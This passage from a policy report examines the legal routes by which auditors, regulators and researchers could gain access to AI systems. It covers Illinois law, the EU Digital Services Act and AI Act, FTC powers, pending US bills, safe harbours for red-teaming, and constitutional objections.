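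| Certified auditors the company hasn't hired | None | Raji's proposal |

### Auditors the company hires

Among American states, Illinois comes closest to compelling access. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the state's rules on safety frameworks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

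The right to "materials" may not include a right to test the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, doesn't mention access to staff or systems. It also lets the developer forbid note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. An auditor could probably tell from documents whether a developer had run the tests it promised, but might not be able to repeat those tests.

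State officials may see less than the auditor does. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. If the developer redacted a worrying finding as a trade secret, officials might have to sue to read it.

In the EU, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to give their auditors all relevant data, let them onto the premises and answer their questions. Under the AI Act, a "notified body" must assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, before they go on sale if the maker hasn't fully applied the EU's technical standards. Notified bodies are testing organisations, mostly private, approved by a national authority. They get full access to the training and test data. If other ways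 of checking the system have failed, they can also examine the trained model, including its parameters.

The EU AI Act gives certified auditors, called notified bodies, a legal right to model data, but the maker usually chooses and pays the auditor. This right will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems start. It also won't help auditors examine hiring or credit-scoring tools, because their makers are allowed to assess the tools themselves.

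### Borrowing the Federal Trade Commission's powers

Raji told Stanford HAI that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could share the access it already has under the FTC Act with qualified auditors. She pointed out that the agency also had a database of complaints, a process for vetting outside auditors and the means to enforce the law, and she thought it could carry out the proposal within a couple of years.

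Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. When it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, it can also issue civil investigative demands for documents and testimony. For example, it could use one to get a tenant-screening company's records if it suspected the company of misleading landlords about its accuracy.

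Passing those records to a fair-housing group would be much harder. Unless the company consents, the FTC Act generally lets only the agency's authorised officers and employees examine material obtained by compulsion in an investigation. The Act makes exceptions for Congress and other law enforcement agencies, but not for independent auditors. An FTC employee who releases such information without authority commits a crime.

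The agency could get around this by hiring the auditor, because its rules let consultants and contractors see confidential material if they agree in writing not to disclose it. The fair-housing group could then calculate the error rate, but as a government-appointed expert rather than the independent auditor Raji had in mind. The FTC would choose the questions, and the group couldn't publish the results without the agency's permission.

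The FTC can also secure outside access through settlements, which can require a company to undergo outside assessments for years. Its 2019 order against Facebook, for example, required an independent assessor whom the FTC had to approve. However, settlements bind only companies the agency has already investigated, and the company typically nominates and pays the assessor.

The FTC's powers also have gaps that matter for AI. They were designed for documents and testimony, and it isn't clear that the agency could make a company run an auditor's tests on a live model. Banks are outside its jurisdiction, so it couldn't demand records from a bank that had built its own credit-scoring tool. The agency is also short of staff. Raji and colleagues note that the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which never passed, called for 75 new positions there.

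Congress could remove the main obstacle with a fairly short amendment that adds certified auditors to the people who may examine the FTC's material and sets penalties for leaks. But the FTC would still decide which companies to investigate, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can dismiss commissioners over those decisions.

### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already provides access for people the company didn't choose. It covers the same very large platforms and search engines as Article 37. For example, a university team could seek access to study whether a social network shows advertisements for well-paid jobs to fewer women than men.

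The team must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit whose main purpose is research. The team must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, show that it can protect the data and promise to publish its results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections or public health. Discrimination in job advertising should qualify.

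Researchers apply for a platform's data to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They can apply in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many large platforms, that is the Irish coordinator. The deciding coordinator checks that the researchers qualify and that they need the data they have asked for. Under the detailed rules, it has up to 80 working days, or about four months, to decide.

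If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator then decides whether to change the request.

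The coordinator can also specify how the team sees the data. For sensitive records, it might require a form of mediated access in which researchers work in a secure computer environment and can take out only their results.

#### What has happened since 2025

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They cover data that outsiders couldn't otherwise see, such as how a platform personalises its recommendations and the results of tests on new features.

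The best-known enforcement so far concerns a separate part of Article 40, which gives researchers access to data that is already public. Non-profit organisations can use this part even if research isn't their main purpose. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

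The fine shows that the Commission will punish a platform for blocking researchers, but it provides little evidence of how the newer route for confidential data works. Platforms have stronger reasons to resist that route because the data is more sensitive.

Article 40 also leaves out many of the people Raji wanted to help. In 2022, Raji and colleagues criticised the Digital Services Act for giving outside access only to academic researchers. The final law is a little broader, but journalists and law firms still can't apply for confidential data unless they work with a research organisation. The article wouldn't cover a tenant-screening company, because its tool has far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users the rules require.

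### The EU AI Act's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission several ways to examine general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act.

If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This power could support white-box testing, depending on how the Commission uses it.

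The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An organisation such as METR could in principle supply them, if they met the Act's requirements for expertise and independence from AI developers. The experts would have legal backing that METR lacked at OpenAI, because the Commission could demand the transcripts and fine a developer that refused. But the Commission would choose the questions, and the experts would report to it rather than to the public.

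Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that withhold information or access. In 2026 it sent its first information request about general-purpose models, which focused on systemic risk, according to the legal commentary on Huxiu. An information request is much milder than an evaluation, because the developer chooses the documents and writes the answers. The AI Office has also opened an investigation into OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion.

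For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, national authorities will be able to see the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documentation doesn't show whether the system has discriminated. In practice, these powers also won't be usable until December 2027. A rejected applicant could complain to an authority but couldn't send an auditor to examine the system.

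### Access bills in Congress

The closest American equivalent to Article 40 is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Senator Chris Coons and colleagues first proposed in 2021 but Congress has not passed. Researchers at universities and some non-profits would submit projects to the National Science Foundation. If it approved a project, the social media platform would have to provide the data, under privacy and security conditions that the foundation would set with the Federal Trade Commission. The bill would also protect researchers and journalists from some lawsuits when they collect public data responsibly.

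The bill covers social media, so as written it wouldn't apply to most AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists proposed adding a safe harbour for research on generative AI, arguing that companies don't test their models adequately after release. The safe harbour would protect outside testers but wouldn't give them access to a developer's internal records.

An earlier frontier AI bill, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, focused on government access. It would have had the Department of Energy run a testing programme that examined a system's training data and weights, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill also provided for third-party evaluations. Its stated purpose was to give Congress empirical data on which to base regulation, according to the text published as the Emerging Technology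 Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

By December 2026, three newer proposals had become the leading ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government itself test models.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four other members, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, but her version keeps the independent verifiers. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

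The July bill has two layers of audit. Large developers would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. The verifier would also cover models that only the developer's own staff use.

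| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Does the developer meet the state's framework rules? | Does it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
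| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Reports at least every six months |

The right to see staff and systems is an improvement on Illinois. An auditor could ask engineers why they ignored a warning, and could reasonably argue that "systems" includes the model. However, the bill limits access to what is "reasonably necessary" without specifying who decides. A developer could claim, for example, that an auditor doesn't need to retrain the model, and the auditor would have to convince the Commerce Department or a court otherwise.

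The verifier would have some leverage in such a dispute. Its report, which goes to the government and the developer at the same time, must describe any important limit on its access. The verifier can also refer a refusal to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. Security rules for verifiers must be "narrowly tailored", whereas a developer could impose stricter limits on its annual auditor, including a ban on taking notes.

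Officials could read the verifier's full report and supporting materials on request. The text is less clear about whether they could read the full annual audit report. One clause gives officials only a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

The developer would still choose and presumably pay its verifier, which invites the leniency that researchers found in Gujarat. The bill's licensing rules are meant to counter this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. The department could also order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, though the bill doesn't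 require regular random checks.

Another provision, however, would bar people harmed in a catastrophe from suing a licensed verifier that had assessed the model, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might agree to assess frontier models, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main one.

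#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would use independent verifiers. If approval depended on the verifiers' findings, withholding records could delay a release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer that withheld records could release its model and risk a fine.

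Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators within AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them to customers or to their own staff. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and a discussion draft shortly afterwards. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, described the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

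Government evaluators don't need the company to hire them again. Working inside the company, they could also examine a model while the developer could still change it, and would rely less on documents the company selected. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. That would leave some time to recruit scarce experts, but several generations of models would be released before then.

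None of the three bills would create the right Raji proposed. They cover catastrophic risks from frontier models, so a fair-housing group could not use them to examine a screening tool. Even for a frontier model, a certified auditor would get access only if the developer or the government hired the auditor.

### Protecting outsiders who test without permission

A more modest approach is to stop companies from punishing people who test their systems from outside. The main federal computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms of service could count as unauthorized access.

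Raji and colleagues mention that the researcher Christian Sandvig and the journalist Julia Angwin joined the American Civil Liberties Union in campaigning against the use of such laws to block audits. Sandvig was also a plaintiff in a lawsuit over plans to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms in this way would not violate the Act.

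The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. By the same reasoning, a researcher with an ordinary account probably doesn't commit a crime by asking a chatbot questions its maker doesn't want asked.

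The risk increases once the company tells the researcher to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban could face a similar claim.

Companies can also sue for breach of contract when someone violates their terms of service. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, an appeals court doubted that collecting public profiles broke the computer-misuse law, but LinkedIn later won because hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Developers' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which people must do to test them.

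Existing protections mostly cover security research. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law needed to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Geiger added that examples of research that legal risk had discouraged would help make the case. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers rarely announce that they have dropped a project.

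#### The proposed safe harbour

Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts.

The second promise matters because a company can suspend an account quickly and loses almost nothing by doing so. A researcher checking whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks much like someone who wants to make one, so an automated filter may ban both. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers should have protected accounts. Alternatively, companies could give researchers a fair and transparent way to appeal.

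Developers can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Checking people in advance reduces that risk, but it also makes it harder for an unknown researcher or a small tenants' group to get legal protection. Another option is to judge conduct afterwards and protect only people who avoided harming real people, collected no more personal data than they needed and reported what they found.

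Reporting a flaw can be difficult even when the researcher is protected. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that software security has established rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but AI doesn't. A flaw in a model can affect every company that has built a product on it, and it isn't obvious whether the researcher should warn all of them.

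A safe harbour would be cheaper than compulsory access and wouldn't require a company to reveal anything new. It would also protect journalists and others who don't want a certificate. Developers could adopt one without waiting for Congress, but a law would be more reliable because developers could withdraw a voluntary promise just when a researcher found something embarrassing.

However, a safe harbour only protects black-box testing. It wouldn't give auditors access to a company's records, which revealed the gap between men and women in the hypothetical hiring audit.

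### Constitutional objections

Companies could challenge an American access law as an unreasonable search, a taking of their property or compelled speech. These objections are serious enough that Congress should write the law with them in mind, but they probably don't rule it out.

#### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that made them show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 because owners who refused could face arrest before any neutral decision-maker had reviewed the demand.

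Demands for large amounts of data can raise the same problem. In 2019 a federal court temporarily blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over records about their hosts every month. An access law that required a hiring company to send regulators all its applicants' records could face a similar challenge.

Agencies have long been able to compel companies to produce records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's power to demand reports as long as the agency has authority to ask, the demand isn't too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A focused request about one tool's error rate would meet this test much more easily than a demand for permanent access to everything a company holds.

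The government can also inspect a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms dealing, so AI developers would have a good argument that this exception doesn't cover them.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A company could therefore object under the Fourth Amendment to a search by an auditor the law required it to admit, even if the auditor was private.

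The safest solution is to let a company challenge a demand for access before it faces a penalty. The FRONTIER Act's access clause provides no hearing for this, and fines of up to $1 million a day could make it too expensive to refuse and wait for a court to rule. Congress could add a quick review by a judge and require the developer to preserve the evidence in the meantime.

#### Trade secrets and entry to the premises

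The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and objected to the agency's use and disclosure of that data.

Disclosing data that Monsanto submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality could be a taking, but disclosing data it submitted after the rules changed was not, because Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. The same reasoning could support a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and a developer could argue the same about selling access to a chatbot.

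It also matters whether anyone publishes the secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. An auditor who examines a model in a secure room and reveals only an error rate leaves the developer's secrets largely intact.

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, has warned that compulsory audits "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Strict confidentiality rules and penalties would partly address this concern about leaks. If a company instead claimed that compelled access was a taking of its property, the usual remedy would be compensation, and the law could otherwise stand.

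A law that places evaluators inside a company could also be challenged as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Evaluators who work in an AI company's offices could be there far more often.

However, the Court treated health and safety inspections differently, particularly when the government requires them as a condition of a permit. Government evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities have a good claim to this exception. A private group with a right to enter is less certain to qualify, so Raji's proposal is more vulnerable on this point than the SAFE AI Act. Remote queries would avoid most of the problem, because the auditor wouldn't need to enter the building.

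#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts examine other compelled statements more strictly.

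In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that a California law was probably unconstitutional in requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court saw this as making companies give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against a law that required it to explain publicly whether its model's risks are acceptable.

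Mandatory access is easier to defend than mandatory publication, because letting an auditor query a model or read records doesn't require the company to say anything. The FRONTIER Act's July text would make developers publish a summary of each audit's findings on their own websites, alongside the redacted report. A developer that disagreed with its verifier could object to having to publish the criticism. Congress could avoid much of this objection by having the Commerce Department publish the reports and letting the developer add a reply.
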